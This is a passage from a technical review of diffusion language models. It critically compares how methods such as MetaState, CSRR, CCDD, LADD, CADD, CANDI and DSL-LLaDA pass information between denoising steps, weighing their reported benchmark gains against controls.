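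*MetaState* includes a control for this, but only for the Instruct models. The control carries no state between steps. It trains the backbone on the same 50,000 examples with LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to the network's weights. On Dream-Instruct, MetaState beats the control by 2.1 points on GSM8K and 4.3 on HumanEval. On LLaDA-Instruct, the margins are 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on HumanEval, where 0.6 is a single problem. The comparison leaves out MBPP, where LLaDA-Instruct gained most from MetaState.

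Dream-Instruct kept about four fifths of its average gain when the memory was reset to zero at every step, so the Dream results are weaker evidence for memory than they first look. The Injector can still process the embeddings when the memory is empty, so it may work as a small extra layer. On LLaDA-Instruct, the same reset cut GSM8K accuracy from 79.5% to 62.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original model. The Injector therefore does serious damage there without the memory it depends on, but even with the memory, accuracy is only one point higher than the original model's.

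Blocking the gradients between steps, while still carrying the memory, removed about half of the average gain over the two Instruct models. Learning across several steps therefore seems to help, but the effect is small and not uniform. LLaDA-Instruct did slightly better on MBPP with the gradients blocked.

MetaState is based on the idea that a model often predicts the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. On a subset of GSM8K, LLaDA-Instruct's full prediction was correct at some step for 79% of the problems, but its final answer was correct for only 63%. With MetaState, the final answer was correct for 66%, while the share correct at some step stayed at 79%, so the model still lost the right answer on 13% of the problems, down from 16%.

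The memory holds information about the problem. A linear model given only the memory ranked candidate numbers, and its score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right number. Always ranking the right number first would score 1, and always ranking it second would score 0.5. For correct intermediate results that LLaDA had not yet written, the linear model scored 0.588, compared with 0.363 for the best control. This doesn't establish that the network uses these results, or that it could not have recomputed them from the text.

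MetaState helped Dream-Instruct most when the model filled large blocks. With blocks of 128 tokens instead of 32, GSM8K accuracy fell to 52.0% without MetaState but only to 74.8% with it. In one printed example, the correct answer was 104, but the original model wrote "13" on the answer line while nearly all of the reasoning was still blank, then completed it to 137 and wrote a false sum to match. With MetaState, it wrote the reasoning from the beginning and reached 104. Some of the benefit may therefore come from writing tokens in a better order, which the modules could have learned to do without carrying much information between steps.

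Passing candidate tokens is an alternative that needs no training. *MetaState* tested the blends from *Latent Refinement Decoding* on both Instruct models and found an average accuracy of 52.6%, compared with 50.7% for ordinary masks and 53.6% for MetaState. However, the 52.6% uses the best of six settings for each test, and the average over all six is only about 51.2%.

### Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement

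Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) proposed Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement (CSRR) in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Like loopholing, CSRR carries the final hidden state at every position to the next step. It lets each position look up information from all positions of the previous step, whereas loopholing adds each vector to the embedding at the same position.

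This lookup happens inside the network's first layer. The layer first mixes information between the current positions as usual, which gives a vector A at each position. Cross-attention from A to the previous step's final hidden states then gives a second vector C, and the layer continues with

A + α × C,

where α sets the strength of the carried state. The first denoising step has no previous state and runs like the original model. The added attention has its own learned matrices, so it can translate the hidden states in a way that loopholing's gains cannot. It increases LLaDA's parameter count by 0.82% and generation time by 3.8%.

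Training runs two passes. The first predicts from the masked text alone. Training then fills in one token, and the second pass receives the updated text and the first pass's hidden states. This is closer to generation than loopholing's training, in which both passes receive the same text. The loss is averaged over the two passes. A stop-gradient separates them, so, as in loopholing, the network learns to use the carried state but does not learn to store information in it for later.

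The training data is S1K, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning. The main version trains the new modules and the backbone's LoRA adapters for 10,000 updates, while a second version trains only the new modules for 20,000.

### What ten problems can show

Zhong and colleagues based the design on measurements of LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The final hidden states of consecutive steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.99, which corresponds to angles of about 8 to 16 degrees. The researchers take this as a sign that the old state is reliable context for the next step.

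The measurements come from the first ten problems of the GSM8K test set. Each run has 64 steps and many positions, so ten runs are enough to show that the similarity is usually high, but not how it varies across kinds of text or how often it drops. The basic finding holds in a larger check that *MetaState* reports, where the similarity averages between 0.974 and 0.978 on two sets of 128 GSM8K problems for both Dream and LLaDA.

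This similarity is harder to interpret. Each step fills in only about two of the 128 tokens, so nearly identical inputs should give similar vectors. The average also includes the problem statement, which never changes. If the network recomputes almost the same vector anyway, carrying the old one forward may add little. Dream and LLaDA have nearly equal similarities, but removing MetaState's memory affected them very differently, so similarity is a poor guide to how much a model needs a carried state.

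Zhong and colleagues removed parts of the network to see which mattered, but they measured accuracy on only ten problems, which is far too few. The intact model solved seven, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%, and each problem is worth ten points. Only the total failures are informative, such as the drop to zero after removing the first four layers. In a later test on LLaDA-Base, several other choices of layers for reading and writing the state did better than the one these measurements had suggested.

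### CSRR against fine-tuning on the same data

The appendix has the comparison that matters most, a LLaDA model that Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned on the same 1,000 questions for the same number of updates, without a carried state. It covers answers of up to 256 tokens but not the shorter limit of 128. All scores are percentages at the full step budget:

| Model and test | Length | Original | New modules only | Fine-tuned, no carried state | CSRR |
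|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Countdown | 128 | 6.25 | 16.02 | – | 18.36 |
| Base, Countdown | 256 | 11.72 | 12.50 | 14.84 | 21.88 |
| Base, GSM8K | 128 | 16.68 | 27.07 | – | 37.38 |
| Base, GSM8K | 256 | 64.75 | 70.13 | 71.34 | 79.23 |
| Instruct, Countdown | 128 | 23.44 | 23.05 | – | 38.28 |
| Instruct, Countdown | 256 | 21.48 | 23.44 | 25.39 | 29.30 |
| Instruct, GSM8K | 128 | 70.43 | 71.95 | – | 74.00 |
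| Instruct, GSM8K | 256 | 78.62 | 80.06 | 83.24 | 83.47 |

On GSM8K with 256 tokens, CSRR raises LLaDA-Instruct from 78.62% to 83.47%, but fine-tuning alone reaches 83.24%. The 0.23-point difference amounts to three problems out of 1,319. MetaState's margin over LoRA on the same model and test was similar, at 0.3 points. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, CSRR solves one more problem than fine-tuning with both the Base and the Instruct model.

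The evidence for the carried state is much stronger on LLaDA-Base. CSRR beats fine-tuning there by 7.9 points on GSM8K, or about 104 problems, far more than the choice of test problems could explain. On Countdown, CSRR leads by 7 points on Base and 3.9 on Instruct. The Countdown scores are consistent with a test of 256 puzzles, so the Instruct lead is probably ten puzzles, which could easily be chance.

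The most striking gain, from 23.44% to 38.28% on Countdown, occurs at the length that has no fine-tuned baseline. Training only the new modules made no difference at that length, where the model solved one puzzle fewer than the original. The gain therefore required changes to the backbone, but it is unknown how much of it those changes would have produced without the carried state. At 256 tokens, changes to the backbone alone produced half of the gain.

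The main results use the best of four values of α for each test. This selection does not inflate the CSRR scores in the table, because each score is unchanged when α is fixed at 0.5.

The control uses the same data but lacks the new attention module, which adds some computation to each pass. More computation can help even without a carried state. *dLoop* (2026), for instance, repeats six of LLaDA's middle layers within each denoising step, before the sampler commits any tokens.

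### A vector for each position or a fixed memory

CSRR's state grows with the text. Each of LLaDA's hidden states has 4,096 numbers, so an answer of 256 tokens carries about a million numbers to the next step, not counting the prompt. MetaState's memory always has 65,536 numbers, a sixteenth as many. At 1,024 tokens, CSRR's state is 64 times as large as MetaState's.

Keeping a vector for each position also records where its information belongs in the text. If one step partly computes the number for a blank, the next step can find that partial result at the same position. MetaState's slots aren't tied to positions, so the Mixer has to select what to keep and the Injector has to direct it back to the right places. When a simpler Injector added the same vector everywhere, Dream-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 46.6% to 41.2%, below the original model's 45.0%. When a simpler Mixer averaged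 over all positions, LLaDA-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.5% to 74.4%.

In return, MetaState's fixed-size memory can keep information for longer. CSRR replaces its whole state at every step, so an early result lasts only if each pass recomputes it or copies it forward. MetaState's gates can leave a stored number unchanged until the model needs it. Going from 32 memory slots to 48 helped slightly on most tests, and going from 48 to 64 made the results slightly worse, so the current tests do not seem to strain the memory's capacity.

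## Diffusing tokens and continuous vectors together

Soft-masking, loopholing, CSRR and MetaState all compute their carried state from the network's earlier outputs. Joint diffusion instead adds continuous vectors that start as random noise. The sampler gradually removes the noise while it fills in the masks, and the network reads both the tokens and the vectors at every step. The randomness lets several positions make the same choice.

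### New York or Los Angeles

Suppose a text contains two neighbouring masks that can only be filled with "New York" or "Los Angeles", each equally likely. A perfect predictor gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each at the first mask, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each at the second. If the sampler fills both masks in the same step, it draws the two words independently, so it writes "New York" in a quarter of runs, "Los Angeles" in a quarter, and "New Angeles" or "Los York" in the remaining half.

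More steps make this clash rare. Under the linear schedule with N equal steps, the two positions receive their tokens in the same step with probability 1/N, so mixtures appear in 1/(2N) of runs. That is 50% with one step, 12.5% with four and 0.05% with 1,024.

Now suppose the network receives the same random number at both positions before the sampler draws. If it predicts "New York" when the number is positive and "Los Angeles" when the number is negative, its predictions at the two masks are certain and always match, and each city still appears in half of all runs.

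A state computed deterministically from an all-masked start cannot do this. Loopholing, for example, starts every run with the same masks and zeros, so its first pass always produces the same hidden states. Those states can only shift probability toward one answer. If they raise the probabilities of "New" and "York" to 0.9 each, mixtures fall from 50% to 18% of runs, but New York appears in 81% and Los Angeles in 1%. Runs differ only after the sampler draws a token.

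The random number also needs time to settle the choice. Let +1 stand for New York and −1 for Los Angeles, and let the noising process turn this number into

z = a × (±1) + b × ε,

where ε is a draw from the standard normal distribution, a² = 1 − t and b² = t. At t = 1, z is pure noise with no connection to the text, so the best prediction is still fifty-fifty. At smaller t, Bayes' rule gives New York the probability sigmoid(2az/b²). For z = 0.8, that is 0.54 at t = 0.99, 0.91 at t = 0.5 and over 0.999 at t = 0.2. If the sampler drew both words at those times, mixtures would appear in 50%, 17% and 0.2% of cases. The vectors therefore prevent clashes only if they become clear before the sampler commits the words that depend on them.

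### The two noising processes of CCDD

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind Random Remask-Denoise, introduced CCDD in *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion*, which first appeared in October 2025. CCDD noises each training text through two independent processes. One masks the tokens on the usual linear schedule. The other gives every position a vector z₀ and mixes it with noise as in the formula above, with a = √(1 − t) and b = √t. At t = 0.5, every position, masked or not, has a vector with equal weights on signal and noise.

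The clean vectors come from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a pretrained text encoder whose weights stay fixed. For each position, it outputs 32 numbers that depend on both the word and the rest of the text. Another version uses RoBERTa, an older encoder, with 768 numbers per position. Zhou and colleagues compared layers of the Qwen3 encoder and found that vectors from the input layer are easy to turn back into words but hard to generate, while those from the last layer are moderately difficult on both counts. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) instead trains the encoder together with the diffusion model, so that the diffusion loss shapes the vectors.

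CCDD does not need two-pass training. The noising process defines what a vector looks like at any time t, so training can produce one directly:

1. Draw a text and a time t, mask the tokens and add noise to the vectors.
2. Run one network on both. It outputs token probabilities and an estimate of the noise in each vector.
3. Add the usual loss at the masks to the squared error of the noise estimates, with equal weights.

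In 15% of cases, training removes all the vectors, so that the network can also work from tokens alone.

A perfect predictor can no longer rely on the current tokens alone. During training, the noisy vectors are made from the clean text and contain information about the hidden words, so the ideal prediction depends on both tokens and vectors. During generation there is no clean text, so the vectors contain only the initial noise and whatever the network's estimates have added.

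Generation starts with every token masked and every vector pure noise. At each step, the sampler commits tokens as usual. It then subtracts the estimated noise from each vector to get a clean estimate, and mixes the two again at a lower noise level. For example, one number in a vector might be 0.9 at t = 0.5, where a and b are both 0.71. If the network estimates the noise as 0.5, the clean value is (0.9 − 0.71 × 0.5)/0.71 ≈ 0.77. At t = 0.4, a is 0.77 and b is 0.63, so the new value is 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.63 × 0.5 ≈ 0.91. The sampler can also add fresh noise during this mixing.

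Zhou and colleagues chose the schedule so that the vectors would become clear before the tokens and guide them. In their ablation, it gave a validation loss of 2.338 on LM1B, compared with 2.586 for a schedule that adds noise faster. But the vectors in that test came from the complete text, so clearer vectors reveal more of the hidden words. The chosen schedule would probably have scored better even if it did not improve generation.

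### What the expressivity theorems establish

Zhou and colleagues also compare what different models with the same architecture and number of parameters could compute in principle. According to their first theorem, continuous diffusion can produce every distribution that discrete diffusion can, as well as some that it can't. To compare the two, they turn texts into vectors with a fixed one-to-one encoder. They also assume that the continuous process adds noise during at least part of its run and is regular enough for its vectors to have a probability density whenever t > 0.

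In the proof, V tokens and L positions allow only finitely many texts, so discrete diffusion puts all its probability on finitely many points. Continuous diffusion spreads probability over the whole space, so no distribution on finitely many points can match it.

This shows that the two families differ, but not that one contains the other. Under the stated assumption, every continuous distribution at t > 0 has a density and the discrete ones do not, so the continuous family can at best approximate them. The theorem also concerns vectors, but once a continuous model turns its vectors into words, it chooses among finitely many texts, as a discrete model does. Zhou and colleagues concede that "the actual gap may be small" for discrete models with enough capacity.

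Continuous diffusion can also reproduce any looped transformer step for step. A looped transformer repeatedly applies the same block of layers, Φ, to its own output. In a deterministic diffusion sampler with T steps, each step replaces z with z + (1/T) × v(z), where v is the direction given by the network. If v(z) = T × (Φ(z) − z), the result is Φ(z), which is one loop of the transformer.

Loops matter because a transformer of fixed depth can perform only a limited number of sequential calculations. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a looped transformer can decide whether a path connects two nodes in a graph if the number of loops grows logarithmically with input length. Under standard conjectures, a fixed-depth transformer without loops cannot do this, even with a logarithmic number of written reasoning steps.

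In the construction, v can be chosen freely, whereas diffusion training ties v to removing noise. In CCDD, that means moving towards the encoder's vectors for a finished text. The theorem does not imply that such training finds weights that carry out a useful intermediate calculation.

Continuous diffusion also has only a narrow advantage over looped transformers. Zhou and colleagues show that a looped transformer given the time t can imitate a deterministic diffusion sampler, with an error that vanishes as the steps get smaller. Continuous diffusion is strictly more expressive only in the random paths it can follow, and only when the loop has no random inputs. The paper also shows that adding tokens to continuous diffusion does not enlarge the set of distributions over vectors that it can represent. Zhou and colleagues expect the tokens to help mainly by making the model easier to train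 and its vectors easier to turn into words.

### CCDD's results and the perplexity leak

Zhou and colleagues built three networks. MDiT, which needs the least computation, adds each vector to the token embedding at the same position. The other two treat tokens and vectors as separate inputs, which doubles the input length. MMDiT has separate weights for the two kinds of input and needs about twice the computation. MoEDiT uses the same attention weights for both kinds and combines several sets of the other weights in proportions that each position determines. It needs about four times the computation in attention and twice as much elsewhere. Training on OpenWebText with eight H100 GPUs took 135 hours for MDiT, 255 for MMDiT and 226 for MoEDiT.

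The table gives validation perplexities, which are comparable only within a row because the tokenizers differ:

| Data and encoder | MDLM | CCDD, MDiT | CCDD, MMDiT | CCDD, MoEDiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1B, Qwen3 | 39.17 | 29.22 | 25.76 | 28.50 |
| OpenWebText, Qwen3 | 33.78 | 29.18 | 26.59 | 21.90 |
| OpenWebText, RoBERTa | 27.39 | – | – | 24.56 |

With nearly the same computation in the main network, MDiT lowers perplexity by 25% on LM1B and 14% on OpenWebText.

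These figures need careful interpretation because the encoder's vectors can leak the words that the model is supposed to predict. On OpenWebText, MDiT scores 11.67 if the evaluation makes the noisy vectors from the complete text. Zhou and colleagues removed this direct leak for the scores in the table. RoBERTa encodes the text with the masks already in place, so its vectors contain nothing about the hidden words. Qwen3 has no mask token, so it encodes the complete text, and the evaluation sets the vectors at masked positions to zero. The vector for a visible word may still reflect a hidden word before it. The RoBERTa comparison avoids this problem and shows a 10% improvement, but with a network that needs more compute.

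Zhou and colleagues report that CCDD with 8 steps has a lower generative perplexity than MDLM with 256. In another test, with 512 steps, the negative log-probability per token is 9.19 for MDLM, 9.06 for CCDD without its vectors and 8.38 with them. (The paper's text swaps the two CCDD settings, so these labels follow its formula.) Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the vectors' effect on the prediction, lowers the figure to 8.25. But 9.19 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9,800, while other papers report 50 to 110 for MDLM. Either the samples are very poor or the evaluation is unusual, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret.

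The puzzle results are easier to interpret. All the models in the next table have six million parameters, and the scores are percentages. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

| Model | Steps or loops | Sudoku | 3-SAT | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion | 2 | 88.6 | 39.2 | – |
| Masked diffusion | 20 | 99.9 | 87.0 | 52.0 |
| Looped transformer | 2 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 60.6 |
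| Looped transformer | 3 | 100.0 | – | 68.2 |
| CCDD | 2 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 67.8 |
| CCDD | 3 | 100.0 | – | 73.7 |

A looped transformer uses no noise and commits no tokens along the way, yet it comes close to CCDD on 3-SAT and matches it on Sudoku. Most of CCDD's advantage over masked diffusion on these two puzzles therefore seems to come from passing a continuous state from one step to the next. On Countdown, CCDD beats the looped transformer by 5.5 to 7.2 points, so joint diffusion may contribute more there.

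### Generating the latent vectors first

*Latent-Augmented Discrete Diffusion Models* (Shariatian, Simsekli and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem from earlier work that quantifies the clash between the two cities. If a sampler draws positions independently, its loss cannot fall below the entropy of the data plus a penalty for each step. The penalty is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of the new tokens and the product of their separate distributions. Each city has a true probability of 1/2, but independent draws give it 1/4, so the penalty is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. A larger network cannot reduce the penalty, because the draws remain independent. The penalty is zero once another variable fixes the city.

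Their method, LADD, supplies such a variable as a separate row of latent vectors. These aren't tied to positions, so a text of 512 tokens can have just 16 or 64 of them. In the text experiments they come from the same frozen Qwen3 encoder as in CCDD. Co-LADD uses continuous latents with Gaussian noise, and Di-LADD uses entries from a fixed list of codes, which it masks like tokens. Both can follow either of two schedules:

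- In the simultaneous schedule, the sampler refines tokens and latents together, and each can influence the other at every step.
- In the latent-first schedule, the sampler finishes the latents and then fills in the tokens with the latents held fixed.

A latent-first model could write either city correctly in a single token step. Shariatian and colleagues tested this kind of case with sequences of 128 binary symbols. The symbols' probabilities follow a ramp that shifts by a random amount, and the symbols are independent once the shift is known. The latent-first models came close to the target distribution with one or two token steps, while MDLM needed many.

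Generating the latents then becomes the difficult step. In the binary test, a predictor given the exact shift has a loss of 0.5075. Di-LADD came close to that, but latent-first Co-LADD reached 0.2558, so its continuous latent must have encoded information about individual symbols as well as the shift. Such detailed latents are hard to generate from noise. This became a bottleneck for text, and Shariatian and colleagues left the continuous latent-first version out of the text experiments.

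The next table compares generative perplexity on OpenWebText at equal generation compute, using 16 latents:

| Compute (GFLOPs) | MDLM | Co-LADD, simultaneous | Di-LADD, latent-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 399.43 | 376.96 | 415.57 |
| 1,600 | 298.40 | 138.74 | 196.26 |
| 3,200 | 132.03 | 126.43 | 166.82 |
| 6,400 | 113.17 | 101.81 | 113.30 |
| 12,800 | 82.38 | 97.88 | 106.93 |
| 25,591 | 81.73 | 90.03 | 94.46 |

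Co-LADD has a large lead at 1,600 GFLOPs, but MDLM reaches a similar score with twice the compute and is ahead at the two largest budgets. This fits the two-city calculation, in which clashes become rare as the number of steps grows. Co-LADD still has to process the latents at every step.

Perplexity on real text is a poor guide to sample quality here too. On LM1B, Di-LADD with 128 latents and the simultaneous schedule had a perplexity of 12.28, against 31.47 for MDLM, yet its generated text was worse at every compute budget. The 12.28 measures only how well the model predicts tokens from latents made from the real text, and leaves out the difficulty of generating those latents.

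### CADD and the noisy vector behind each mask

*Continuously Augmented Discrete Diffusion model for Categorical Generative Modeling* (CADD; Zheng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) adds a noised copy of the model's own embedding of the hidden word to the mask embedding, so it needs no separate encoder. The noise grows with t, so information about the word is lost gradually rather than all at once. At committed positions, the vector adds no information beyond the token. Training takes one pass and uses only the token loss.

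In generation, each mask starts with its own random vector. After each pass, the sampler fills some masks and updates the vectors at the rest, using the embedding of the likeliest token as its estimate of the hidden word. Suppose this token is "cup", and the signal's share of the vector's variance rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in this step. The formulas then give

new vector = 0.26 × "cup" + 0.73 × old vector + fresh noise,

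with a standard deviation of 0.37 for the noise. The old vector already contains earlier guesses, so a candidate can keep some direct influence for several steps. An average of all token embeddings, weighted by probability, can replace the single candidate, which brings CADD close to soft-masking with added noise.

The vector always comes from the correct word during training but from the network's guesses during generation, so a wrong guess can reinforce itself, as in loopholing.

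The sampler can also average the predictions from K different noise vectors, which takes K times as much computation. In the two-city case, averaging over many draws would restore the even odds at each word and bring the clashes back. The main experiments use K = 1. With that setting, CADD took half an hour to generate 5,000 texts on eight H100 GPUs, the same as MDLM.

On OpenWebText, CADD beat MDLM on MAUVE and generative perplexity at every step count from 128 to 4,096. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 steps lowered CADD's generative perplexity from 44.6 to 35.3 and raised its MAUVE by 0.3, while MDLM got slightly worse. Clashes between independent draws are already rare at 1,024 steps, so something else must explain CADD's improvement, perhaps the repeated refinement of the vectors.

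Zheng and colleagues also trained a coding model with CADD, using the procedure and data budget of DiffuCoder, a masked diffusion model of about seven billion parameters. CADD raised accuracy from 67.1% to 72.0% on HumanEval (eight more problems solved), from 74.2% to 75.7% on MBPP and from 12.8% to 17.6% on BigCodeBench-Hard. They also continued training a finished DiffuCoder model with CADD, which reached 73.8% on HumanEval and 73.9% on MBPP. Because that model had more training than DiffuCoder, its gain on HumanEval does not isolate the effect of the vectors.

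### Why CANDI keeps some tokens clean

Earlier attempts to generate text by diffusing only vectors mostly fell behind masked diffusion. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2025), in *CANDI*, explain this with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the slot of the correct token and 0 in every other slot. Gaussian noise of standard deviation s does two kinds of damage:

- It can push some wrong slot above the correct one, so that the largest number no longer identifies the word.
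- It increases the share of wrong slots above the correct one, which is Φ(−1/(s√2)) on average, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The two measures are equal with two tokens, but with 50,257 tokens, noise of about s = 0.24 makes half of the words unidentifiable even though the correct slot still outranks about 99.9% of the wrong ones. Noise low enough to leave enough readable words is too easy to remove to teach the model much, while higher noise leaves the model no readable words to learn from. Pynadath and colleagues call this mismatch temporal dissonance.

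CANDI controls the two kinds of damage separately. Masking determines which positions stay clean, and only the others receive noise, whose level follows its own schedule. Because some words stay clean, the network can learn that "York" often follows "New". During generation, the sampler commits some positions at each step and moves the vectors at the others towards the network's average prediction. Storing a number for every vocabulary entry would take a lot of memory, so a faster version draws a token from the prediction and uses its embedding to approximate the average.

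Pynadath and colleagues compare curves of generative perplexity against entropy, because a small change in sampling temperature (which controls how varied the samples are) can reverse a ranking based on single scores. On OpenWebText, CANDI has a better curve than MDLM at 8, 16 and 32 steps but only an equal one at 64, so its advantage disappears with more steps, as LADD's does. Because CANDI uses continuous vectors, its generation can also be steered by adding an ordinary classifier's gradient to each update. With this method, CANDI beat guided MDLM at generating small molecules with chosen properties.

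### Adapting an eight-billion-parameter model

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DSL-LLaDA*, go further and commit no tokens until the end. Their June 2026 method adapts LLaDA-8B-Instruct with just 1,000 training updates. Each token gets a random direction e, a vector of length 1 with 100 numbers, and each position receives

z = γ × e + √γ × ε,

where γ sets the amount of information. At γ = 0 the vector is zero and works like a mask. A converter compares z with the directions of all tokens and turns the result into weights. LLaDA then receives the weighted average of its own token and mask embeddings, so its input stays in familiar territory, and a person can at least list the tokens with the largest weights.

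To generate an answer, the sampler starts every position with a random direction and raises γ step by step. At each step, the network predicts a distribution over tokens for each position, and the sampler moves that position's vector towards the average direction of the 512 most likely tokens. Each step runs the network twice, once to predict the change and once to correct it. After the last step, the sampler picks the most likely token at each position. This final choice involves no random draw, so the noise in the vectors has to determine which of two equally good answers is produced.

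Yu and colleagues tested the model on summarization, with the number of network passes as the budget. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. Each cell gives the score of the original LLaDA and then that of DSL-LLaDA:

| Data | 8 passes | 16 passes | 32 passes | 64 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 25.2 → 28.4 | 29.0 → 30.4 | 28.8 → 32.0 | 24.8 → 32.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 23.1 → 28.1 | 28.2 → 33.0 | 25.4 → 35.1 | 18.2 → 35.8 |
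| PubMed | 11.9 → 29.4 | 20.2 → 32.2 | 36.5 → 36.9 | 42.2 → 39.5 |
| arXiv | 10.6 → 27.3 | 16.2 → 28.6 | 33.8 → 32.9 | 40.8 → 34.9 |

DSL-LLaDA scores higher than LLaDA on all four datasets with 8 or 16 passes. With 64, LLaDA is ahead on PubMed and arXiv, where the reference summaries are long. LLaDA's scores fall on the other two datasets because it stops too early, writing summaries of only 12 to 14 words, so part of DSL-LLaDA's lead there comes from its summaries being a better length. Forcing LLaDA to write more made it repeat itself. In open-ended generation with at most 16 passes, over 60% of adjacent word pairs in its lengthened texts were repetitions, compared with less than 9% for DSL-LLaDA.

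The extra training alone does not explain the change. Yu and colleagues trained a control on the same data and for the same number of updates as DSL-LLaDA, but with ordinary masks. When they replaced 30% of the words in a text with random ones, the control recovered 10.4% of the replaced words and left 90.6% of the other words unchanged. DSL-LLaDA recovered 48.5% and left 98.7% unchanged.

The method works less well when the prompt allows more possible answers. On creative writing prompts, 24% of the outputs were degenerate, with many positions converging on the same common words, compared with at most 4% in summarization, where the source document already narrows the choice. This is a serious limitation, because shared randomness should be most useful when many answers are possible.

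### What passes between steps and what it costs

The five methods differ widely in what they carry and where they put it:

| Method | Passed to the next step | Compute per step, relative to ordinary masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| CCDD | Tokens, and 32 or 768 numbers at every position | About the same if added to the embeddings; two to four times as much with separate inputs |
| LADD | Tokens, and a separate row of latents, such as 16 or 64 for 512 tokens | Higher, because of the extra inputs |
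| CADD | Tokens, and a noisy embedding at every mask | About the same with one noise vector |
| CANDI | Tokens, and a noisy vector at every open position | About the same with the faster sampler |
| DSL-LLaDA | 100 numbers at every position of the answer, but no committed tokens | Two network passes |

CCDD's figures cover only the main network. Training also requires vectors from an encoder about six times that network's size, but generation does not need the encoder. During generation, the continuous vectors change at every step, even when the sampler commits no token, so the sampler cannot skip idle steps as it can with MDLM. Latent-first LADD can be an exception, because its latents stay fixed while it generates the tokens.

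## Where the measured gains come from

A carried state could improve a model's scores in at least four ways:

- The next pass can reuse results that an ordinary model would have to compute again.
- The state goes through the network at every step, so it can hold the result of a much longer calculation than one pass allows. This is extra serial depth.
- Two-pass training takes more computation per update, which might improve any model.
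- The model may simply write less varied text, which lowers generative perplexity whether or not the text is better.

### Reuse and serial depth in loopholing

Jo and colleagues tested whether reuse alone explains the gains by generating text in 1,024 steps and replacing the carried state every k steps with a new one, computed in a single pass over the current text. Generative perplexity improved as k grew, whereas reuse alone would predict that a fresh state works nearly as well as an old one. The network always had some state to work from, so something useful seems to build up over many steps, which favours serial depth. But they did not report entropy for these runs, and a longer-lived state might also have lowered perplexity by making the text more predictable.

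The results of their autoregressive experiment are harder to explain by depth. They fed the hidden state behind each token into the next position's input, again with two-pass training, so the chain of layers grew with every token. Generative perplexity fell only from 34.40 to 34.21. Perplexity on real text improved by 4%, from 17.27 to 16.57, close to the 5% that loopholing achieves in masked diffusion. Single predictions therefore improved about equally in both kinds of model, but only the diffusion model wrote much better text.

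Jo and colleagues explain the difference by how much sampling discards at each step, one distribution in an autoregressive model and hundreds in a diffusion model. An autoregressive Transformer also already reuses most of its work, because it keeps its internal vectors for earlier tokens and accesses them through attention. The large gain in diffusion therefore seems to come more from reuse, or from some other benefit specific to filling many blanks at once, than from depth alone.

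Extra layers within a pass do not reproduce the gain either. Adding a small two-layer network to the path of the carried state lowered perplexity on LM1B only from 25.95 to 25.87, and a similar addition to MDLM lowered it from 27.60 to 27.21. This rules out extra parameters as the main cause, but two small layers add little to a chain that repeats twelve Transformer layers at every step. A better comparison is the 24-layer MDLM from the scaling test, which had a generative perplexity of 85.62, compared with 49.13 for the 12-layer loopholing model. The deeper model had only a tenth as many updates, but training length hardly affects this score. The 12-layer MDLM scored 103.52 after 200,000 updates and 108.94 after a million.

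A loopholing model got worse when trained through more of the long chain, though such training might be expected to help if the chain performs a useful calculation. Jo and colleagues gave a finished model another 10,000 updates with three or four passes per example and let the training signal flow back as far as the second pass. Generative perplexity rose from 49.13 to 83.08 with three passes and to 60.07 with four. They suspect that the network came to depend on particular states it had learned to produce for itself. However, the training settings may have caused the rise, because three passes did more damage than four and there was no control with 10,000 more updates of the usual kind. Training across steps did help *MetaState*.

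The size of the gain also depends on what is passed between steps. In models trained for 200,000 updates, passing on a token drawn from the network's prediction lowered generative perplexity from 103.52 to 93.71, while passing on the hidden state lowered it to 55.04. Both versions used two-pass training, so the training procedure cannot explain the larger gain. The comparison does not show that the next step needs the whole hidden state, because a drawn token is a poor summary of a prediction. Soft-masking passes at most three candidates per blank and lowers generative perplexity by 53% in its own set-up, about as much as loopholing's 55%.

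### Early steps and idle steps

Soft-masking helps most at the start of a run. Hersche and colleagues switched the feedback off for parts of generation in Dream-7B, without retraining it for this. The table gives average accuracy on HumanEval, MBPP, GSM8K and MATH-500 at a quarter of the full step budget:

| Steps with soft-masking | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 34.4 |
| First 80% | 34.4 |
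| First 50% | 34.3 |
| First 20% | 33.3 |
| Last 80% | 30.0 |
| None (fine-tuned with ordinary masks) | 31.4 |

Using feedback only in the first fifth of the run gives 1.9 of the 3 points gained over ordinary masks. Without feedback in that fifth, accuracy falls below that of ordinary masks. The benefit appears early, when nearly every position is blank and the sampler has to commit several tokens at once. If it came from long serial computation, it should appear late, after the state has gone through many passes.

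*PreDiff-LM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that feeds its previous probabilities back through a learned projection. With half of the tokens masked, removing the feedback raised perplexity from 69.0 to 214.0. *PreDiff-LM* suggests that the feedback improves agreement between masked tokens predicted together.

Soft-masking's gains don't seem to come from idle steps. In a timing run over 1,024 steps, the sampler called the network 651 times with soft-masking and 636 times with ordinary masks. Hersche and colleagues attribute the 15 extra calls to soft-masking's more detailed input, which they think changes more often. But both counts are close to the 648 predicted by the formula for idle steps, and chance alone could explain the difference.

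The blends change after every pass, even when the tokens do not, so a sampler that ran the network whenever a blend had changed would have made close to 1,024 calls. This one evidently checked only the tokens and reused its last prediction when they had not changed. Soft-masking therefore did not refine any prediction during idle steps, nor did it reduce their number, which the schedule fixes. The timing script comes from Wang and colleagues, and the text tests also follow their set-up, so the MAUVE gains probably arose without any network calls during idle steps.

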